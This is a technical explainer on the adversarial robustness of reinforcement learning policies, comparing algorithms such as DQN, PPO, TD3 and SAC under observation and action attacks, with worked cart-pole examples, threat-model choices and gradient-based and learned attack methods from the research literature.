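# Comparing the adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning algorithms, and choosing a policy to deploy

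## Policies, training algorithms and attacks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to choose actions that collect reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. Researchers have trained policies to play games, move robots, drive cars and manage energy use. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a policy keeps collecting reward while an attacker alters what it observes or what it does. Several training algorithms, including DQN, PPO, TD3 and SAC, can produce a policy for the same task, and two policies that perform equally well in normal operation can perform very differently under attack.

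### A cart and a pole

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a simulation in which a pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track. The state is the full condition of the simulated world at one moment, here four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The observation is the input the policy receives. It is the same as the state in this simulation, but not in an Atari video game, where the policy receives only the picture on the screen.

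At every step, the policy picks an action, a push of fixed force to the left or right. The simulator applies the push and returns a new observation and a reward of +1. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° from upright, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, so the best possible return here is 500. Training algorithms usually work with a discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The size of a reported loss depends on which return is used. If the pole falls at step 250, the plain return is half that of a full episode, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted return drops by less than 8%, from about 99.3 to about 91.9.

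A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one.

### How the main algorithms produce a policy

All the algorithms below store what they learn in neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The algorithms date from 2013 to 2018 and are still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on TD3, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how to code a DQN.

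DQN (deep Q-network) learns action values. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their network one output per action. On the cart it would return two numbers, say 61 for left and 64 for right, and the policy would choose right because its value is larger. Training moves each Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The training examples come from a memory of past steps. During training, the program also takes some random actions to explore, but without them the policy is deterministic. The actions must be discrete because choosing the largest output requires a finite list. A continuous action can be divided into settings, but the number of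 combinations grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a seven-jointed arm, which has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions with only three settings per joint.

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) adjusts a stochastic policy directly. One output of the network, the actor, gives the probability of each action, and another, the critic, estimates the expected return from the current state. The update makes an action more likely in a state if the rewards that follow exceed the critic's estimate, and less likely if they fall short. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran many copies of the task in parallel to keep the experience varied. They also added a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy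 spreads its probability over the actions, to keep the policy from settling on one action too early. A2C is the same method with synchronized updates across the copies. Both methods handle discrete and continuous actions.

An update of this kind can overshoot and ruin a working policy, so TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how much each update changes the policy. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes it, TRPO makes actions that did better than expected more likely, but caps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy is stochastic, and its actions may be discrete or continuous.

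PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in the same work, has a similar effect but takes less computation. It takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the cart's policy pushes right half the time in some state, there is no gain from raising that probability above 60% in one round of updates. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no limit. PPO policies are stochastic. For discrete actions, the network outputs a probability for each action, and for continuous ones, it outputs the mean of a bell curve from which the policy draws its action.

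DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) extends DQN's ideas to continuous actions. A critic learns Q(s, a) from a memory of past steps, much as DQN does. An actor maps each state to a single action, and training adjusts the actor to increase the critic's estimate of that action's value. For a cart that accepts a force of any strength, the actor would output one number, the force. Lillicrap and colleagues added noise to the actions during training but not during testing, so the tested policy is deterministic.

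TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) addresses a weakness in DDPG, whose actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates by mistake. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) trained two critics, used the lower of their estimates as the target and updated the actor less often. TD3 also adds noise to the actions used to train the critics. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* explains that this gives nearby actions similar values. Like DDPG, TD3 learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions.

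SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a stochastic actor on continuous actions. It encourages randomness by adding αH to the reward r at each step, where H is the policy's entropy and the temperature α sets the weight of the entropy term. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) adjusted α automatically during training to keep the entropy near a target. Like TD3, SAC uses a replay buffer of past steps and the lower of two critics' value estimates.

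| Algorithm | Policy | Actions | Experience used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | deterministic, apart from exploration | discrete | stored |
| A2C, A3C | stochastic | discrete or continuous | fresh |
| TRPO, PPO | stochastic | discrete or continuous | fresh |
| DDPG, TD3 | deterministic | continuous | stored |
| SAC | stochastic | continuous | stored |

DQN and TD3 cannot train on the same task in their original forms. An experimenter who compares them must also change the cart's controls from two fixed pushes to a force of any strength, and a difference in robustness may come from that change. PPO and A2C can train on both versions, so they can help separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the algorithm.

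A policy trained stochastically may run deterministically once deployed, and the result of an attack on one mode is not evidence about the other. For example, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced SAC, tested the trained policy using its mean action instead of a random draw, and on a simulated four-legged walker the mean action generally earned a higher return. The same tests also turned off PPO's noise.

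### Attacks on the cart

An observation attack changes the policy's input but not the true state of the world. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, that such a change affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision at that step. If the policy chooses between two fixed pushes, left and right, the attacker has to switch that choice, whereas a slightly false reading can make a continuous force slightly wrong.

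Suppose the attacker makes the angle sensor read 0.05 radians (2.9°) too far to the left, so that a pole leaning slightly right looks upright. A policy that uses only the pole's angle and angular velocity holds the reported angle at zero, so the pole actually leans 0.05 radians to the right. The pole keeps that lean only if the cart accelerates steadily underneath it, at about 9.8 × 0.05 = 0.49 metres per second squared. If the cart starts at rest in the middle and the track is measured in metres, it reaches the limit, 2.4 metres away, in about 3.1 seconds. With the 0.02-second time step listed in the OCaml package *fehu*, a third-party port of the task, the episode ends at roughly step 160, with the pole still far from the 12° limit.

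A policy that also weighs the cart's position behaves differently, because the position reading offsets the false angle as the cart drifts to the right. If a radian of lean counts twenty times as much as a metre of drift, the balance point lies 1 metre from the centre, and the episode can run to step 500. This calculation uses simplified physics and can't replace an experiment, but it shows how two policies can both have a clean return (the return without an attacker) of 500, yet have attacked returns of about 160 and 500 under the same small fault. The clean return doesn't show this difference because it is capped at 500.

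The attack budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, in a stated norm and unit. A norm turns a change in several numbers into a single size. The L∞ norm takes the largest individual change, so an L∞ budget of 0.05 lets the attacker shift all four of the cart's readings by 0.05 each. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of squares, and the same 0.05 then allows only 0.025 each if the attacker shifts all four equally. Units matter as much. A shift of 0.05 in the angle is almost a quarter of the lean that ends an episode; in the cart's position it is 2% of the travel. (The symbol is overworked: DQN's rate of random exploration and PPO's band also go by ε.)

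In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's parameters. Suppose a policy multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and pushes right if the sum is positive. An attacker who knows the weights can move every reading by the full L∞ budget, ε, in the direction that works against the push. This shifts the sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the largest shift the budget allows. Against a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input in place of the weights. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters and must rely on the policy's behaviour. One option is to try different sensor offsets and keep the one that ends episodes soonest. Another is to train an imitation of the policy and attack that, hoping the attack also works on the original. A third is to use a learned attacker, a second policy trained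 by reinforcement learning to lower the first one's return.

An action attack changes the action after the policy has chosen it and before it takes effect. For example, the cart's policy chooses to push right, and the attacker changes the push to left. With only two actions, a change can't be small, so the budget has to limit how often the attacker intervenes, for example to one reversed push in ten. Where the action is a force, the attacker can instead add or subtract up to ε newtons. Schott and colleagues give the example of a car that steers at an angle slightly different from the one its policy chose. After an action attack, the policy still receives a true reading of the result and can correct for it on the next step, whereas under a constant sensor offset it never gets a true reading. Good resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the other. An attacker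 may also be able to move the cart itself or change the physics, and the threat model has to specify which of these powers to assume.

Natural robustness is the robustness of a policy that was not trained to resist attacks. Most comparisons of DQN with PPO, or of TD3 with SAC, are essentially about whether one standard algorithm yields more naturally robust policies than another. Robust training changes the training so that the policy withstands a stated class of attacks. Schott and colleagues express this aim as the max-min problem of finding the policy with the highest return under the worst permitted attack. For the cart, that could mean training with the angle sensor off by up to 0.05 radians. The policy that ignores the cart's position would then earn about 160 during training, which would push the algorithm away from that policy.

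### One algorithm, many policies

A training algorithm starts from random parameters and explores at random, and if it has a memory, it also draws examples from that memory at random. The training seed initializes the random number generator used for all these choices. Running PPO on the cart with ten seeds produces ten policies, any of which could fairly be called "the PPO policy".

Training runs of the same algorithm can differ a great deal. Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG several times on Torcs, a car-racing game. Some runs produced policies that could complete the circuit, while others produced nothing sensible. How much runs vary also depends on the algorithm. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, five runs of SAC on a simulated humanoid gave fairly consistent results, while five runs of a deterministic variant varied widely. Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 over a large number of seeds because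 they were concerned about reproducibility.

Those are all clean returns. There is some reason to expect at least as much scatter under attack, because standard training selects for clean return and leaves the policy's response to a false reading largely to chance. The two cart policies above earn the same clean reward, so training on clean reward alone might produce the first with one seed and the second with another. An experimenter has to measure how wide the scatter is for a given algorithm and task.

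A statement such as "PPO is more robust than DQN" compares two samples of policies, so it is only as reliable as the sampling. The A3C paper by Mnih and colleagues shows how the sampling can differ between methods, though it concerned speed of learning and not attacks. In one comparison on five Atari games, they averaged DQN over five runs with different seeds and fixed settings, but averaged each new method over the best five of fifty runs with different learning rates. They disclosed this, and it may not have changed the outcome, but it compares the top tenth of one group with five unselected runs from another. A robustness comparison made this way would be a poor guide to what the next training run will produce.

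For someone who deploys a single policy, the average over seeds may not be the right quantity, because the attacker will face that one policy, with its own seed and weaknesses. Suppose five seeds each give attacked returns of 480, 470, 460, 450 and 140 for algorithm A, and 370, 360, 350, 340 and 330 for algorithm B. A has the higher average, 400 to 350, but someone who deploys one untested policy from A has a one-in-five chance of getting a far worse return than any of B's. Someone who can train five policies and attack each of them before deployment should prefer A, because they can discard the bad one. The better algorithm therefore depends on whether the policies will be tested before one is chosen.

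## Deciding what the attacker can change

Testing policies before choosing one requires deciding what the attacker can change. The main choice is between an observation attack and an action attack. These lead to different mathematical problems, and the policy that is more robust to observation attacks can be less robust to action attacks.

Both problems build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. An MDP has states, actions, a reward R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ and a probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A policy π chooses action a with probability π(a|s) when its input is s. In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every starting state, and it can be deterministic, stationary (the same rule at every step) and Markov (using only the current input).

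### When the attacker changes the observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an attacker to this model and calls the result a state-adversarial MDP. The attacker is a function ν that maps the true state s to the state ν(s) that the policy sees. The policy acts on ν(s), but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. The set B(s) contains every state the attacker may show in place of s. For the cart, an L∞ budget of 0.05 defines one such set.

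The value under attack, Ṽ(s), is the expected discounted return from state s when the attacker does as much harm as B allows. It satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The false state ŝ appears in the equation only as the policy's input. The attacker picks the ŝ that leads to the lowest combined immediate reward and future value. For a small task, a program can find Ṽ by applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

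If the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false states it can show, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The policy and the simulator form its environment. On the cart, the attacker would see the true readings, choose false ones and lose a point for every step the pole stays up. Zhang and colleagues proved that the best attacker in this MDP is also the best attacker on the policy. A best attack therefore exists and needs no randomness. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can also train an attacker, which is how learned attackers are made. A badly trained attacker does less harm than the best one, so the policy's return under its attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return.

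### A task with no best policy

Finding the best policy against such an attacker is much harder, and Zhang and colleagues gave a small example in which there isn't one. The task has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, stay and move. Moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. In S1, moving pays 1 and staying pays nothing. In S2 and S3, staying pays 1 and moving pays nothing. The attacker may show any state as any other, and γ is 0.99. (The printed list of transitions for S2 and S3 contradicts the paper's own diagram and values, which fit the version here.)

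Without an attacker, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3. It gets a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. An attacker can reduce this return to zero by showing S1 as S2 and showing both S2 and S3 as S1, so that the policy always picks the action with no reward. An attacker can do the same to every deterministic policy that uses both actions.

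If a policy acts the same way whatever it sees, an attacker can't affect its actions by changing what it sees. The table lists each policy's value under attack from each starting state. The first four rows are Zhang and colleagues' figures, and the last two were calculated by applying the equation above to two more policies.

| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
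| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move by coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

No deterministic policy matches the coin flip from all three starts, so the best policy under an observation attack may have to be stochastic. Even with randomness, no policy is best from every start. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as always staying does, so it could never move in those states. Because the attacker can show S1 in place of S2 or S3, the policy could never move when shown S1 either. But then it would earn nothing from S1, where a coin flip earns 50.

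This is weak evidence in favour of algorithms that learn stochastic policies, such as PPO and SAC. The coin flip resists the attack because its probabilities don't depend on the input, whereas a learned stochastic policy's probabilities can change sharply when a reading changes.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy that remembers past observations could do better. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the same three states to prove that memory doesn't solve the problem. To earn anything from S1 when the readings are true, a policy must at some point move after a run of S1 readings. If the episode starts in S3, an attacker can show the same run of readings, and the policy will then leave S3 and lose reward. They also proved that, in finite tasks, a best policy with memory exists once the probabilities of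 the starting states are fixed. The starting states are therefore part of the test when policies are compared. In the table, staying with probability 0.9 is better than 0.99 if episodes start in S1, and worse if they start in S2 or S3.

Memory can help either the attacker or the policy. When Kaplowitz and colleagues let both use the past, the policy's value fell from 0.25 to 0 in a four-state game they built, but rose from 0.759 to 0.817 over 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway. Without an attacker, the Freeway value was 0.857. The Freeway result required an uncertain start, because from the default start a fixed sequence of actions was optimal and false observations could not affect it. Their method gives near-exact solutions only for short tasks, since every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30. Memory is useless against some attacks. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial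 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) notes that past observations carry no extra information if the attacker shows every state as the same state.

### A bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much value an observation attack can take from a policy. It depends on how far the policy's action probabilities move when the attacker swaps the true state for a permitted false one. They measured this with the total variation distance, D, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no action. With two actions, D is simply the change in the probability of either one. If D is the largest such distance over all states and all permitted swaps, and R_max is the largest absolute reward in one step, their bound is

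largest loss in value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D.

The constant contains a small error because the first of the two terms added in the proof lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With that factor restored, the constant simplifies to 2R_max/(1 − γ)².

A direct argument gives the same result. At each step, the attack changes the action with probability at most D. One changed action can reduce the return by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), the difference between receiving a reward of R_max at every step and receiving −R_max at every step. The discounted sum of the probabilities of a change over the episode is at most D/(1 − γ). Multiplying these two bounds gives the corrected bound.

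For γ = 0.99, the printed constant is 19,802 × R_max and the corrected one is 20,000 × R_max, a difference of 1%. Both are far larger than the most an attack can lower a policy's value, which is 200 × R_max, the gap between the best and worst possible values. The bound is therefore uninformative unless D is below 200/20,000 = 0.01. If rewards are never negative, the largest possible drop is 100 × R_max, and D must be below 0.005. On the cart, where every reward is 1, a policy that pushes right with probability 0.700 on the true reading would have to keep that probability between 0.695 and 0.705 on every permitted false reading.

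The requirement is just as strict for continuous actions. If a PPO policy draws its action from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, D = 0.01 corresponds to shifting the mean by about 2.5% of that standard deviation. For a deterministic policy, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is informative only when no permitted change alters any of the policy's actions, in which case it confirms that the policy loses nothing. In most cases, the bound is useless for comparing a DQN policy with a PPO policy.

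A policy can also fail the test and still be robust, because the bound assumes that every changed action lowers the reward as much as possible, and it takes the largest D over all states, including states the policy may never visit. For example, the cart policy that weighs its position changes its pushes under a false angle reading and can still complete all 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues used the bound mainly as a reason to penalize large changes in the action distribution during training, in SA-DQN, SA-DDPG and SA-PPO.

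### When the attacker changes the action

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two models of action attacks. In both, the policy and the attacker see the true state and each choose an action, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the attacker's strength. The models differ in how they combine the two actions.

Under replacement, the attacker's action takes effect with probability α and the policy's action with probability 1 − α. Tessler and colleagues linked this to sudden events, such as someone pushing a robot. They proved that a stationary, deterministic policy is optimal here, as in an ordinary MDP, and that the value is the same whichever side commits to its policy first. Because only one of the two actions takes effect at each step, the attacker's choice at that step doesn't change which action is best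 for the policy, so the policy gains nothing by randomizing. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) builds on this model, with an attacker who takes control with probability at most ρ.

Under mixing, the action that takes effect is (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the policy's action and ā is the attacker's. This requires continuous actions, because a weighted average of two actions must also be a valid action. Tessler and colleagues linked mixing to a constant interfering force or to a robot that is heavier than expected. They proved that the best policy may have to be stochastic. If both sides must use deterministic policies, the result may also depend on who commits first.

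A one-step example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a vehicle has to steer around an obstacle straight ahead. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the reward is the absolute value of the steering, so going left or right works equally well. Let α be 0.1.

Under mixing, a policy that always steers fully right earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because the attacker steers fully left. A policy that chooses full left or full right by coin flip averages 0.9, because the attacker's contribution helps on one side as much as it hurts on the other. Under replacement, the attacker does best by steering straight ahead, and both policies earn 0.9.

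The coin flip helps under mixing only because the attacker in this model acts without seeing which way the policy chose. An attacker who intercepts the command on its way to the steering can see that choice and push the other way, which brings the coin flip back down to 0.8.

Mixing is also different from adding a bounded disturbance. On a cart with a force limit of 10 newtons, mixing with α = 0.1 shrinks the policy's push to 90% of its size and then adds up to 1 newton in either direction, whereas a bounded disturbance only adds force. Both could be described as a 10% action attack, even though they give the policy different tasks.

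### The same policies under both attacks

The three-state task shows how much the rankings can differ. The policy that moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3 scored zero under the observation attack. Suppose instead that the attacker can't alter observations but replaces one action in ten, on average, with the worst one available. The same policy then gets an average reward of 0.9 per step, so its value is 90 from every start. No policy can do better, because the attacker can always choose an action that gives no reward.

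The policy that always stays was worth 100 from S2 and S3 under the observation attack. Under the replacement attack, its value falls to about 16 from S2 and 8 from S3, because forced moves eventually take it to S1, where it stays and earns nothing. The two attacks have different kinds of budget, so their strengths aren't comparable. But for episodes that start in S2 or S3, the order of the two policies reverses, so anyone who tested only one attack would have picked the wrong policy for the other.

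According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. If observation attacks are excluded, an optimal Markov defence can be computed efficiently. Someone testing a policy against action attacks in a small simulated task may therefore be able to compare it with the best possible policy, but this comparison may not be possible for observation attacks.

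### The choices in a threat model

A threat model has to specify the channel, the part of the system that the attacker alters. The usual terms can be misleading. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "state perturbation attack" for an attack that leaves the true state unchanged, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies observation attacks as perturbations of the state space. To tell which channel is attacked, a reader can check whether the next state depends on the true state or the altered one. A threat model can also allow any channel, as in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the attacker can act on any component of the MDP, from the observations to the transition probabilities.

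The budget needs a norm and a unit. In their Freeway test, Kaplowitz and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 500 in the picture. If the change is spread evenly, it is about 2.7 grey levels per pixel, which is hard to see, but the same budget could turn three black pixels white. If an experimenter rescales the cart's readings before the policy receives them, ε = 0.05 no longer means 0.05 radians. An experimenter can also limit the attacker without using a norm. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an attacker who may change the speed limit on a road sign but may not turn it into a stop sign, because that would be too easy to detect. Any of these sets of allowed changes may not match what a real attacker could do.

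How often the attacker can act matters as much as how large each change can be. The attacker in the state-adversarial model can act at every step, while Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attacker acts only at selected steps. It also matters whether the attacker chooses the steps or they are random. If one in ten of the pushes on the cart is reversed at random, the policy usually has several steps to recover between reversals. An attacker allowed the same number of reversals, 50 in 500 steps, could make them all in a row and topple the pole.

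The threat model should specify what the attacker can observe, as well as whether it knows the policy. The worst-case value Ṽ assumes an attacker who knows the policy and sees the true state at every step, but a real attacker might do only one of these. For a stochastic policy, the threat model should also specify whether the attacker sees the action before interfering, since this determined whether the coin flip helped in the steering example.

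The last choice is the attacker's aim. In most tests, the attacker tries to lower the return, but Zhang and colleagues also cite an attack that steers the policy to a chosen state. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) studies tasks that have a cost as well as a reward, with one attacker that maximizes the cost and another that maximizes the reward. Each aim gives the attacker a different MDP to solve. If a robot's cost is its number of collisions, an attack could cause many more collisions without changing the return, and a comparison of returns under attack would not detect this.

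A complete threat model for the cart could be that the attacker shifts the angle reading by up to 0.05 radians at every step, knows the policy's parameters and the true state, doesn't see the policy's random draws, and tries to minimize the undiscounted return.

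## Running attacks that are fair to every algorithm

A threat model limits what an attacker can change, and an attack searches within those limits for a change that lowers the policy's return. Outside small tasks, no search is guaranteed to find the worst change, and when a search fails, the return stays high and the policy looks robust. An attack that searches more effectively against DQN policies than against PPO policies will therefore make PPO look more robust, even if it isn't. The attacks below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, first those on observations and then those on actions.

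### Random noise

The weakest attack adds random noise to the observation. Under an L∞ budget ε, the experimenter can draw the noise for each reading uniformly between −ε and ε, or flip a coin for each reading and add or subtract the full ε. The coin-flip version is the better control because the gradient attacks below also use the full budget.

Every comparison needs random noise as a control to show how much a more sophisticated attack adds, which is sometimes nothing. Yiren Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that random noise often disrupts policies as effectively as sophisticated attacks do, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Adversarial thinking*, a post on the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

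The advantage of a gradient attack over random noise should grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a policy adds up d readings with equal weights w. The worst change shifts the sum by εdw, while moving each reading up or down by ε at random typically shifts it by ε√d × w. With the cart's four readings, the worst change is twice as large as the typical random one. With the four 84 × 84 pictures that an Atari policy often receives (28,224 numbers), it is 168 times as large. Random noise is therefore a fairly serious test on the cart but a very mild one on an Atari game.

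### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the policy's gradient to choose the direction of each change. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to reinforcement learning. The attacker takes the action a* that the policy favours for the observation x, defines the loss J(x) = −ln π(a*|x), and adds

ε × sign(∇J(x))

to the observation. Each input moves by the full ε in the direction that makes the favoured action less likely. The method assumes that the favoured action is a good one.

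A policy for the cart might use only the pole's angle and angular velocity. It computes z = 10 × angle + 2 × angular velocity and pushes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The pole leans 0.03 radians to the right and is falling further at 0.1 radians per second.

1. The sum is z = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the policy pushes right with probability 0.62.
2. The gradient of J is −(1 − 0.62) × (10, 2), or about (−3.8, −0.76). Both signs are negative.
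3. With ε = 0.05, the attacker lowers both readings by 0.05, to −0.02 radians and 0.05 radians per second.
4. The sum is now −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the probability of pushing right falls to 0.475.

If the policy always takes the more likely action, it now pushes left and the pole falls faster. Coin-flip noise of the same size would change z by −0.6, −0.4, 0.4 or 0.6, and only −0.6 would reverse the push.

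Huang and colleagues also gave versions for other norms. Their L2 attack moves the observation a distance of ε√d along the gradient, and their L1 attack applies a total change of εd to the inputs that matter most. In the example, the L∞, L2 and L1 versions shift z by 0.60, 0.72 and 1.00, although all three are labelled ε = 0.05. The L1 version shifts z the most because it applies its entire change to the angle.

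Where the attack enters the system also matters. In many of Huang and colleagues' tests, a change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 at least halved the return. That change is only a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit picture, so it disappears if the software converts the picture to 8 bits after the attack. Two policies with different preprocessing can therefore face different attacks.

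Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For DQN, Zhang and colleagues used

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (ε/K) × sign(∇J(xₖ)).

On the linear policy above, PGD ends where FGSM does, because the signs of the gradient never change. On a neural network, PGD can change direction between steps as the gradient changes. But with K steps of ε/K, an input moves by the full ε only if the sign of its gradient stays the same at every step. Larger steps, with a return to the nearest permitted observation after each, let the attacker make up for a bad start. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) used ten steps of ε/10, and on a lunar landing task FGSM did more harm to its DQN policy than PGD did.

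### Attacks that look beyond the favoured action

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the whole action distribution as much as possible. It looks for the permitted observation ŝ that maximizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's distributions on s and on ŝ. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, that means maximizing

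(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

With a single action, this is the squared shift of the mean divided by the variance. For DDPG, which has no variance, Zhang and colleagues set Σ to the identity matrix. The expression has its minimum, zero, at ŝ = s, so its gradient is also zero there. An attack that starts from the true state and follows the gradient therefore never moves, so they added random noise to each step.

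None of the attacks described so far uses the reward, so the largest change in the policy's action is not necessarily the most harmful. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small grid world to show this. The routes to a reward of +1 and to a penalty of −1 share a square, and both continue to the right from there. An attacker who always pushes the policy away from its preferred action interferes at that square and can prevent the policy from reaching the penalty. The best attacker lets the policy move right, then misleads it into the penalty later.

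A critic-based attack does use an estimate of the reward. It starts at the true state s⁰ and repeats

sᵏ⁺¹ = sᵏ − η × proj[∇Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ))],

where the gradient is taken with respect to sᵏ, η is the step size and proj keeps the result within the budget. The attacker wants a false reading that makes the policy choose an action with a low value in the true state. An earlier version took the gradient of Q(sᵏ, π(sᵏ)), which also rewards the attacker for showing a state that merely looks bad. Zhang and colleagues corrected this and found that the new form did more harm.

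A critic attack uses the critic learned in training, and algorithms learn different critics. DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn Q(s, a), the value of an action in a state, but PPO learns only V(s), the value of the state. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked PPO by looking for the false state with the lowest V. But a false state with a low value doesn't necessarily make the policy act badly in the true state. A critic attack on PPO is therefore weaker than one on TD3, regardless of how robust either policy is.

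Robust Sarsa removes this dependence by training a new critic for each finished policy. The experimenter runs the policy, records each state, action and reward together with the next state s′ and action a′, and fits Q to minimize

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first sum trains Q to predict the policy's return. The second penalizes the critic if its estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, because the attacker would otherwise follow those jumps even where they are errors. The new critic then replaces the old one in the critic-based attack. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one that produced the most damaging attack. They also built a hybrid attack that minimizes a weighted sum of the Robust Sarsa and MAD losses.

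The table gives their results for one PPO policy on each of three simulated robots. Each number is the average return over 50 episodes, under an L∞ budget of 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic (lowest V) | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
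| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa with MAD | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Walker2d, someone who ran only the noise, critic and MAD attacks would have concluded that the policy keeps about 97% of its return, but the Robust Sarsa attack removed 80% of it. On Humanoid, the policy's return was higher under the critic attack than under no attack, though the clean return varied so much between episodes that the difference may be chance.

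### Learned attackers

SA-RL trains a network, the attacker, to solve the attacker's MDP while the policy under attack, the victim, stays fixed. At each step, the attacker outputs a number between −1 and 1 for every input, and the victim receives the true state plus ε times those numbers. An algorithm such as PPO trains the attacker over many episodes. Unlike the earlier attacks, SA-RL can do less harm now in order to do more later. It also needs no gradient from the victim, so it works the same way on a DQN policy as on a PPO policy.

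Learning an attack takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. The attacker has four numbers to choose on the cart and thousands on an Atari game, and Qiaoben and colleagues note that learned attackers can be inefficient on such large inputs. PA-AD makes the learning problem smaller by training a "director" to choose how the victim's action should change, so it doesn't have to learn which pixels to change. An "actor" then uses gradient steps to find an observation that produces the chosen change. The actor still needs the victim's gradient, so PA-AD can fail where PGD fails.

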